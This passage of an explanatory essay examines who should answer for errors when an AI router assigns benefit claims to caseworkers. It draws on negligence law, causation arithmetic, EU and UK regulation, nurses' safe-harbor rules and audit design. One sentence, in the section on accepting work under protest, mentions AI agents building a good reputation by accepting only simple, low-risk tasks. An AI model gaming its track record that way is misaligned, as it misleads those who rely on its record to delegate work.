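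This is close to the argument against the benefits agency. It concerns a rate of harm, and it places responsibility on whoever could have seen and changed that rate. It still requires fault, so a hospital isn't liable just because some patients get infections.

In 2010 a Pennsylvania appeals court extended the principle of corporate negligence to nursing homes in *Scampone v. Grane Healthcare*, a case about understaffing. According to the law firm Marshall Dennehey's summary, *The Pennsylvania Superior Court Expands the Doctrine of Corporate Negligence*, the court also held that the jury should have been allowed to consider punitive damages, because former employees had testified that the home was short of staff. In 2012 the state's Supreme Court held that a nursing home and its affiliated companies can be directly liable if their relationship with the resident creates a duty of care, as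 the Superior Court of Pennsylvania (2015) noted in another understaffing case.

The jurors in the original *Scampone* trial answered separate questions about the home and its employees. They found that the home had failed to oversee its nurses, that it knew or should have known this, and that the employees were also negligent. An inquiry at the benefits office could ask the same questions about the agency and X, and finding one at fault wouldn't require clearing the other.

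These cases come from one American state, and many countries make it hard to sue a public body for damages. The patient also has to link the staffing to the injury. In a later nursing-home case in Pennsylvania, the plaintiff complained that the court had rejected an understaffing claim because no expert had testified to that link.

### Which errors did the schedule cause?

The link is especially hard to prove when a policy only makes a common error more common, as the unbroken run does. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all 210 of X's errors are wrongful denials. If a claimant knows only that X wrongly denied their claim, the chance that the schedule was the cause is

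$$\frac{210 - 150}{210} = \frac{60}{210} \approx 29\%$$

In most civil cases in Britain and the United States, a claimant must show a more than 50 percent chance that the defendant's fault caused the harm. The man with the back injury would therefore lose, as would each of the other 209 claimants if they sued one at a time, and the agency would pay nothing for 60 errors that its policy demonstrably caused.

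In the Überlingen court case, investigators had recordings of the last minutes before the collision and could see what a second controller would have been free to do. A wrongful denial leaves much less evidence of what the caseworker was thinking.

The 29 percent assumes that the schedule never prevents an error. Perhaps the practice X gets from an unbroken run sometimes helps X to spot a detail that X would otherwise have missed. If the schedule prevents $p$ errors, it must cause $60 + p$ to produce the same total, and the chance becomes

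$$\frac{60 + p}{210}$$

If it prevented 50 errors, it would have caused 110, and the chance for each wrongly denied claimant would be 52 percent. The totals alone are therefore not enough to work out $p$, and 29 percent is only the lowest figure that fits these error rates.

If the schedule prevents no errors, a claimant who relies only on error rates can win only if the schedule more than doubled X's rate. If it had raised X's rate from 15 percent to 29 percent over 1,000 cases, it would have caused 140 of the 290 errors, or 48 percent, and every claimant would lose. At 31 percent, it would have caused 160 of 310, or 52 percent, and all 310 claimants could win, including the 150 whose claims X would have denied anyway. An agency could therefore pay nothing for a policy that nearly doubles the error rate, but after a slight further increase have to pay for more errors than the policy caused.

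#### Evidence about a single claim

Claimants can make a stronger case if they know how late in the day X decided their claim. Suppose X's error rate stays at 15 percent for the first 800 claims of the day, and the schedule raises it only for the last 200. X would then make 120 errors on the early claims and 90 on the late ones, 60 of them due to the schedule. Someone whose late claim was wrongly decided has a 67 percent chance of being one of the 60 and could win. Someone whose early claim was wrongly decided would know that the schedule wasn't to blame.

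The router's logs would show the order, but the agency holds them. A claimant who can't get the logs has only the 29 percent figure to rely on, so an agency may be better protected if it keeps poor records.

X has the same problem. If the manager marks X's record for each error, X can argue each time that the schedule caused it, and the manager can correctly reply that it probably didn't. But X would end the year with 210 marks, 60 more than under a better schedule.

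The man can still get his benefits, because on appeal he only has to show that he was eligible, not why X thought otherwise. Proof of the cause matters if he wants compensation for something that late payment doesn't repair, such as losing his home. A court could avoid the all-or-nothing result by awarding every claimant 29 percent of their loss. If each of the 210 had lost $7,000, each would receive $2,000, and the agency would pay $420,000, the full cost of 60 errors. Courts have accepted versions of this in a few areas, such as some asbestos illness cases, but it isn't the usual rule. It would also give most of the money to people whom the schedule didn't harm.

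#### Evidence about the policy

An audit can compare X's error rate on similar claims under two schedules without identifying the 60 people, preferably by choosing at random which days have an unbroken run. Experienced reviewers would then decide the same claims again without knowing X's answers. The auditors would need about 640 claims under each schedule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 15 to 21 percent. With 1,000 very hard claims a year, that would take about 15 months.

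Such an audit could establish that the policy causes about 60 errors a year, and roughly what it would cost to prevent them. That is enough to judge the agency, even though it doesn't show whether the man's case was one of the 60. A legislature or an audit office could demand an explanation on this basis, much as American lawmakers questioned officials about the veterans' claims queue without first proving that it had harmed a particular veteran. Individual lawsuits are a poor way to enforce good routing when the harm is spread thinly across many people, so someone other than the victims will usually have to bring the complaint.

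### Control in one place and accountability in another

A policy that blames the person assigned the case is unfair, and it may also lead to more errors. In *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) theorize that control enables people to prevent bad outcomes, and accountability to an employer, a court or some other forum gives them a reason to. The theory predicts fewer failures when the same people have both.

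The two can come apart in either direction:

| | What it means | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability without control | Someone must answer for results they can't change | X answers for all 210 errors but can't change the schedule |
| Control without accountability | Someone can change the results but doesn't have to answer for them | The agency can change the schedule but doesn't have to answer for the 60 extra errors |

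Grote and colleagues point out that one misalignment can produce the other when someone with control passes accountability to someone without it. The agency does this whenever it puts a mark on X's record for an error that the schedule caused. X then wants fewer errors but can't break up the run. The agency could do so, but its reports show only X's errors. Grote and colleagues cite Uber as a real example of a powerful company resisting accountability, because it refuses to disclose the algorithms that match drivers with customers. This matching is also a kind of routing, although it assigns passengers to drivers rather than cases to staff.

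The theory also covers systems that learn. If an AI system is simple, explainable and leaves the final decision to its users, Grote and colleagues think the users can be accountable for the outcomes. If the system is more complex and has stopped learning, accountability moves to the developers, who can restrict how people use it. If it keeps learning and even the developers can't properly control it, the developers' senior managers become accountable for how it works.

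The theory fits routing only if we consider the assignment and the claim separately. However simple the router is, its output is an assignment, and X makes the final decision only on the claim. An official who read the theory quickly might miss this and conclude that X is accountable for everything.

The theory's main principle is that people should answer only for what they control, so there is also some tension in holding managers accountable for a system that nobody can control. The best reply is that managers control whether to use such a system and how much testing to pay for. This would undermine the claim that a learned policy has no author. The agency can't always predict what the router will learn, but it can forbid more than, say, ten very hard claims in a row and switch the router off if errors rise.

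Nobody has yet tested the theory as a whole, and Grote and colleagues invite other researchers to examine its six propositions. Much of the support comes from older work on offices and machines, such as a 2006 study in which being accountable caused less stress for people who had more say over their own work. Grote and colleagues also assume a fairly simple arrangement in which one organisation builds a system for another, and they only indirectly consider the people whom the decisions affect. The prediction about the benefits office seems plausible, but it would be useful to know whether agencies that have to publish their routing errors make fewer of them.

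### AI that allocates work under EU law

European Union law will regulate some routers as a risk to the people who receive the work. The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it allocates tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour, traits or characteristics, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains. The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines give work-allocation tools as examples of high-risk systems, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

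A router that chooses a caseworker by predicting how often that caseworker will be wrong would probably be in this category, while one that sends the next file to whoever is free probably wouldn't. The agency might argue that routing only prepares for a human decision and so falls under the Act's exception for some preparatory tasks. But the exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and predicting a caseworker's performance closely resembles profiling. Under the Canadian approach, by contrast, a sorting tool on its own needs no impact assessment.

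The high-risk rules for such systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the parliament's researchers updated in October 2026. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, postponed them because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The AI Act as passed in 2024 requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, so a caseworker in X's position would at least know that the router existed.

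## Arrangements that keep blame matched to control

Telling X that a router exists gives X no control over it. To match blame to control, the agency has to give X more say over the conditions of the work or take responsibility for them itself. Drivers, nurses, air traffic controllers and bankers have arrangements that do one or the other. Nobody seems to have tested any of these on an AI router, so applying them to the benefits office takes some guesswork.

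### Immunity while the car drives itself

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets someone sit in the driving seat of a self-driving car without being criminally responsible for how it drives. The government must first authorise the car, which means deciding that it can drive safely and legally, in specified places and conditions, with nobody watching the road. A company takes on general responsibility for keeping the car up to that standard. While the car drives itself, the person in the seat is the "user-in-charge". The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that this person must be awake, sober and qualified to drive, but may watch a built-in screen, which turns off when the car needs them to take over.

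The immunity wouldn't have helped Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber crash. Her job was to watch the road, and a car that needs someone to do that doesn't count as self-driving.

When the car wants a human driver, responsibility moves in stages:

1. The car issues a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. The period has to be long enough to prepare and take over.
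2. Until the period ends, the car must keep driving safely and legally, and the user-in-charge keeps the immunity.
3. Someone who takes over answers for their own driving from then on. They still aren't responsible for the results of what the car did earlier, unless their own driving after the handover was also careless and contributed.
4. If nobody takes over in time, the car gives another signal and the immunity ends. The car must still deal safely with the situation, for example by stopping. If it doesn't, the person is immune from offences that result from that failure.

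The Act sets no length for the period. The department points to a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which requires at least 10 seconds, and has called for evidence on how safely drivers can resume control.

Complete immunity would make no sense for X, who actually decides the claim. The rule for someone who has taken over fits better. X would answer for reading the file carelessly but not for the agency's decision to leave out the older papers. The duty to allow enough time is also worth copying, because it falls on whoever designs the handover. Assigning X forty claims a day would breach that duty if a proper reading takes half an hour.

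One weakness is that, under the users-in-charge chapter of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, people who claim the immunity in a criminal case must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't run out. Much of the evidence will be in the car's data, though the government can require companies to collect and share it. A company could also protect itself by programming the car to hand control to the user-in-charge at the slightest difficulty. The agency could do the same by deferring more claims, since every deferral gives a caseworker something to answer for.

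Nobody knows yet how well the immunity works. The government can't authorise a car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which was still a draft when ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) came out in September. Permits for self-driving taxi and bus services became available in May 2026, but in July much of the Act still depended on further regulations, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government plans to finish implementing the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

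### Accepting work under protest

Nurses in Texas who receive an unsafe assignment can use a procedure called safe harbor. Suppose a hospital gives a nurse twice the usual number of patients. Before starting, the nurse tells the supervisor that the assignment could breach the nurse's duty to patients, and makes a short record of the request. The nurse writes a fuller account before going home. The nurse and supervisor look for a solution, such as calling in a colleague. If they can't find one, the nurse normally does the work anyway, and a committee of other nurses decides within 14 days whether the assignment was acceptable. The nurse can refuse outright if the work would be illegal, or so far beyond the nurse's skills that it would put patients at unjustifiable risk.

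If the nurse asked in good faith, the employer can't retaliate and the state nursing board can't discipline the nurse for accepting the assignment. But patients can still sue, and the protection doesn't cover unrelated mistakes or anything the nurse did before asking. A nursing administrator who believes in good faith that the committee got it wrong doesn't have to follow its decision.

At the benefits office, a procedure like this would give X a little control over the conditions, but it would probably be more useful as a record of who knew what. Once X has reported that forty claims are too many, the agency can't say nobody told it. The report should go to the official who sets the limit as well as to the team manager, who can only move individual claims.

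X should also be able to challenge a pattern, such as three months of very hard claims, because no single claim would show the problem. Lee and colleagues found that workers under AI managers needed to be able to do this, and they recommend letting staff raise such challenges collectively. If twelve caseworkers object to the same limit, it is hard to blame one person's slow reading.

Committee proceedings in Texas are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often nurses win or whether hospitals then change their staffing. A nurse with too many patients also has little time to fill in a form, and may know that objecting will pass the extra patients to a colleague. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that departing from an AI's recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending", and a legal right to object doesn't remove that feeling.

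Caseworkers could abuse the procedure by returning difficult claims to keep their records clean. Tomašev and colleagues see the same danger with AI agents, which could build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The agency could abuse it too, by arguing that X accepted the workload because X never objected. But people often can't tell when a claim is beyond them, so their silence is weak evidence that they accepted the workload.

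### Reviewing the assignment as well as the decision

After the man's appeal, reviewers would ordinarily ask what X did wrong. In a better review, they would also ask why X had the claim and what resources X had for handling it.

Safety specialists in aviation and medicine use the term "just culture" for a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness and deliberate harm. To tell these apart, the psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test, which he credited to Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine a colleague of similar training and experience in the person's place and ask whether the colleague would probably have acted differently. If not, blaming the person does little except hide the system's faults.

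Imagination is a poor guide here because investigators know how the case ended. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge whether other doctors' care had been appropriate. When they changed a patient's injury from temporary to permanent and left everything else the same, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. Reviewers who know that the man was eligible will likewise find X's mistake more obvious than it was.

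The office could instead actually run the test by planting copies of the claim in colleagues' queues with the names changed. Suppose ten colleagues receive it late on a forty-claim day and six deny it, while ten others receive it on a quiet day and only one does. X's mistake would look fairly normal for the conditions. The groups are small, though, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 6 percent of the time. The exercise would also take nearly seven hours, at ten and a half minutes per hurried reading and half an hour per careful one. It makes sense to reserve it for errors that cause serious harm and a random sample of others, and to pool the results.

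For each claim, reviewers would need a routing record containing:

- the settings in force, including the thresholds, the costs of errors and the workload limits
- the router's estimates for every option, including the caseworkers it didn't choose
- how many claims X had already decided that day, and how hard they were
- which papers came with the handover and which the system left out
- any attempt to return or move the claim, and what the manager did about it
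- the result of any later appeal or audit.

X needs to see the record too, at least after deciding the claim, since seeing the router's estimates beforehand might influence the decision. Because the agency holds the records, it would be sensible for any gap in them to count in X's favour. Otherwise X would be like the British driver who has to prove what the car was doing. A manager could also use the records to watch X's every pause, so the office should limit who can open them and why.

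There is some evidence that protection of this kind brings problems to light. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers had evidently been leaving many mistakes unreported, though more reports don't necessarily mean safer flights.

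The substitution test can show that someone's behaviour was normal, but not that the normal practice was safe. At Zurich, most controllers would probably have let a colleague go and rest during the night shift, because that was the custom. If all of X's colleagues skip the medical papers, reviewers should clear X of being unusually careless and then ask why the agency tolerates the habit.

### Fairer performance figures

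X's raw error rate depends partly on which claims the router sent them. A fairer figure compares X's errors with the number an average colleague would have made on the same claims. Hospitals do much the same when they compare how many of a surgeon's patients died with how many were expected to die, given how ill they were.

When X and Y split the hard claims evenly, they averaged 22.5 percent wrong on very hard claims and 7.5 percent on moderately hard ones. Using those averages as the standard gives:

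| | Raw error rate | Actual errors | Expected errors | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, very hard claims spread out | 15% | 150 | 225 | 0.67 |
| X, very hard claims in an unbroken run | 21% | 210 | 225 | 0.93 |
| Y, moderately hard claims | 10% | 100 | 75 | 1.33 |

X now correctly looks better than Y, but still looks worse than it should because the standard allows for difficulty and not for X's unbroken run. If the run would raise anyone's error rate by the same proportion, allowing for it makes the expected number 315 and returns X's ratio to 0.67.

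The agency shouldn't get that allowance, because it chose the schedule. Its own figure should be adjusted only for the difficulty of incoming claims. The office makes 390 errors a year and would make 350 if it broke up X's run with simple claims, so its ratio is 1.11. Each party's figure should be adjusted for what that party can't change. An office that publishes only one adjusted figure will either blame X for the schedule or hide the schedule's effect.

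New York State's experience with heart surgeons suggests how people might game such figures. The state began publishing death rates adjusted for patients' risk around 1990, and the adjusted rates fell sharply. But hospitals also recorded chronic lung disease, which raised the expected number of deaths, in a growing share of patients. That share rose from about 7 to 17 percent in two years, an increase too large to be explained by sicker patients alone. Later research by David Dranove and colleagues found signs that surgeons and hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania had also avoided very ill patients.

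At the benefits office, somebody other than the vendor and the caseworkers should therefore check the difficulty labels on a sample of claims. The standard also goes out of date if only X decides very hard claims. Sending 50 of them a year to Y would help, though it would add seven or eight errors when X is fresh. With only one year's results, Y's true error rate could still be anywhere from about 17 to 43 percent, so the office would have to combine several years. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar inefficiency, but their aim is to keep people in practice by giving them some work they wouldn't otherwise get.

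### A name on the policy

An agency can be formally accountable while nobody in it feels responsible for the router. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations have to assign oversight of an AI system to particular people and train them. They distinguish between correcting individual outputs as they occur, changing the system after watching many results, and enforcing the rules. The team manager can correct an assignment by moving the claim. Someone with authority over the settings has to make changes to the system, and an auditor who doesn't report to that person has to enforce the rules.

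The agency could name one official as the policy owner. That official would approve the router's objective, thresholds and workload limits, and would have to answer caseworkers' protests and audit results in writing. The official would also need the power to lower a limit or switch off the router without asking permission.

British banks have worked under a similar system since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a failure in their area. In 2018, a botched computer migration at the bank TSB locked customers out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not properly checking that a supplier was ready.

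#### Isn't this just another crumple zone?

The chief information officer's job included checking the supplier, so the fine isn't obviously unfair. But an agency could easily name a middle manager with no budget as policy owner, then blame that person for the workload.

British law on automated vehicles has a version of this problem. The government may require a company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the safety information it supplies. If the company gives false information or withholds information, the nominee also commits an offence unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. The company has a similar defence, but it doesn't protect the nominee. In principle, the company could be acquitted while the nominee goes to prison. Other senior managers are liable only if they consented to the offence or connived in it, so managers who don't ask questions may avoid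 liability.

Companies can't nominate anyone without that person's consent, which gives some protection. A policy owner at the benefits agency would also need a record of what they asked for and who refused. If the owner requests two more caseworkers so that the limit can come down, and the head of the agency refuses, the head should answer for the limit from then on. An owner who can't lower a limit, pause the router or get a written reply from the head lacks the control the job requires and should turn it down.

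### Who pays

Employers generally have to compensate people injured by their staff's negligence at work. This puts the cost on the party with more money and more control, but the employee may still end up paying. In the 1957 British case *Lister v Romford Ice*, a lorry driver reversed into his own father, who worked for the same firm. The firm's insurer paid the father and then, in the firm's name, successfully sued the son for the money. Insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

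An employer can indemnify its staff by promising not to recover its losses from them. American federal employees have stronger protection. Since 1988, people harmed by a federal employee's ordinary negligence on the job have had to sue the government instead of the employee. However, under the discretionary function exception, the government isn't liable for its officials' policy choices, and a workload limit could well count as one. The government might then have to pay for an employee's carelessness but not for a schedule that makes carelessness likely, which is nearly the reverse of matching blame to control.

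For the benefits agency, the indemnity should cover everything short of deliberate harm and recklessness, and the liability should cover the allocation policy as well as the decisions. Indemnity can also fail without anyone going to court, because X can pay nothing and still take the blame by losing a promotion over the mark.

### What Google DeepMind researchers propose

Tomašev and colleagues' framework for delegating work to AI systems and people covers several of these problems. They want the contract for a task to protect whoever accepts it as rigorously as whoever assigns it. The contract would include compensation if the delegator cancels the task and a right to renegotiate when circumstances change. The parties would also agree beforehand how the delegator may monitor the work.

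One proposal for long delegation chains is to add "liability firebreaks", set points where whoever holds the task must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. A permanent record would show who delegated what to whom. Where an AI manages people, the same proposal includes sometimes giving tasks to a group, or going through a qualified human intermediary, so that the AI doesn't weaken relationships between colleagues. Routers would also track junior workers' progress and send them tasks at the edge of their current skills.

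A firebreak suits the benefits office well. The agency would accept liability for whatever happens after the router assigns a claim, and couldn't pass that liability on to X. Elsewhere, the framework lets liability run down the chain. If A suffers a loss because of C's work, A holds B liable, and B then seeks recourse from C. That seems fair between companies, but when C is a caseworker, it lets an employer recover the loss from its employee, as in *Lister v Romford Ice*. The agency would therefore need to put the firebreak directly above X.

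Much of this framework is designed for markets in which AI agents bid for tasks and software enforces the contracts. A salaried caseworker can't bid for a claim or renegotiate the terms during a shift, though a union might negotiate the same protections once for the whole office. The paper proposes the framework but reports no trial of it.

### Would protected caseworkers stop caring?

A caseworker who is never liable for mistakes, and who can point to a workload limit, might read less carefully. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied how immunity affected treatment in American military hospitals, where patients on active duty couldn't sue for negligence but their family members could. In 2019 they reported suggestive evidence that immunity cut spending on inpatient care by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors who could be sued had apparently been ordering some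 treatment just to protect themselves. But the doctors also had professional standards to meet and patients in front of them, while the caseworker may never see the person whose claim they deny.

Fear of blame can also fail to improve people's judgement. Grote and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced biased judgements only when people understood the bias. If X misreads gaps in employment records and rarely hears how appeals turn out, the threat of blame won't correct the misreading, but feedback might.

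These arrangements also leave X answerable for carelessness, and they could make it easier to catch. At present, skimming a file gets X into trouble only if the decision was wrong and somebody finds out. If auditors reread one file in ten, each file X handles has a 10 percent chance of being checked, whatever the outcome. Frequent checks with mild consequences might well keep people more careful than rare, poorly targeted punishment. The agency could test this by comparing audited error rates before and after the change.

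### X's denial with everything in place

Suppose the agency has adopted all of this. One morning the router gives X forty claims, and X files a protest. The manager moves five claims to colleagues, which leaves X twelve minutes for each of the others, and forwards the protest to the policy owner. The claim from the man with the back injury reaches X at ten to three. A handover note warns that the system has left out papers more than two years old. X could put the claim on hold and ask for the missing papers, but doesn't. X assumes the gap in the man's employment record means he left work by choice, and denies the claim.

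The man appeals and wins. The agency pays what it owes him, covers the interest on a loan he took out while waiting, and doesn't ask X to pay any of it. Reviewers plant copies of the claim, with the same handover note, in ten colleagues' queues on similarly busy days. Seven deny it without asking for the older papers. X has to explain the denial but gets no mark on their record.

The reviewers then look at the assignment. The records show that the policy owner asked for two more caseworkers in March and the head of the agency refused. The owner changes the handover rule so that older papers come automatically when someone has a gap in their employment. The owner also lowers the limit to thirty claims a day and publishes the longer waiting times that result.

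| Who | Answers for | To whom | On what record |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Not asking for the older papers | The reviewers | The file, the handover note and the planted copies |
| Team manager | Leaving X with 35 claims after the protest | The policy owner | The protest, the rota and colleagues' workloads |
| Policy owner | The limit of forty until March, and the two-year rule | The head of the agency and an outside auditor | The history of the settings and the audited error rates |
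| Vendor | Whether the router's estimates allow for workload | The policy owner | Predicted and actual errors at different workloads |
| Head of the agency | The limit after March, the compensation and an explanation | The legislature and the man | The refused request, the agency's adjusted figures and the routing record |

The result would be different if X had received ten claims that day and had skipped the medical papers containing the explanation. If nine of the ten colleagues then read the papers and awarded the money, X would get the mark, and the agency would still pay the man.
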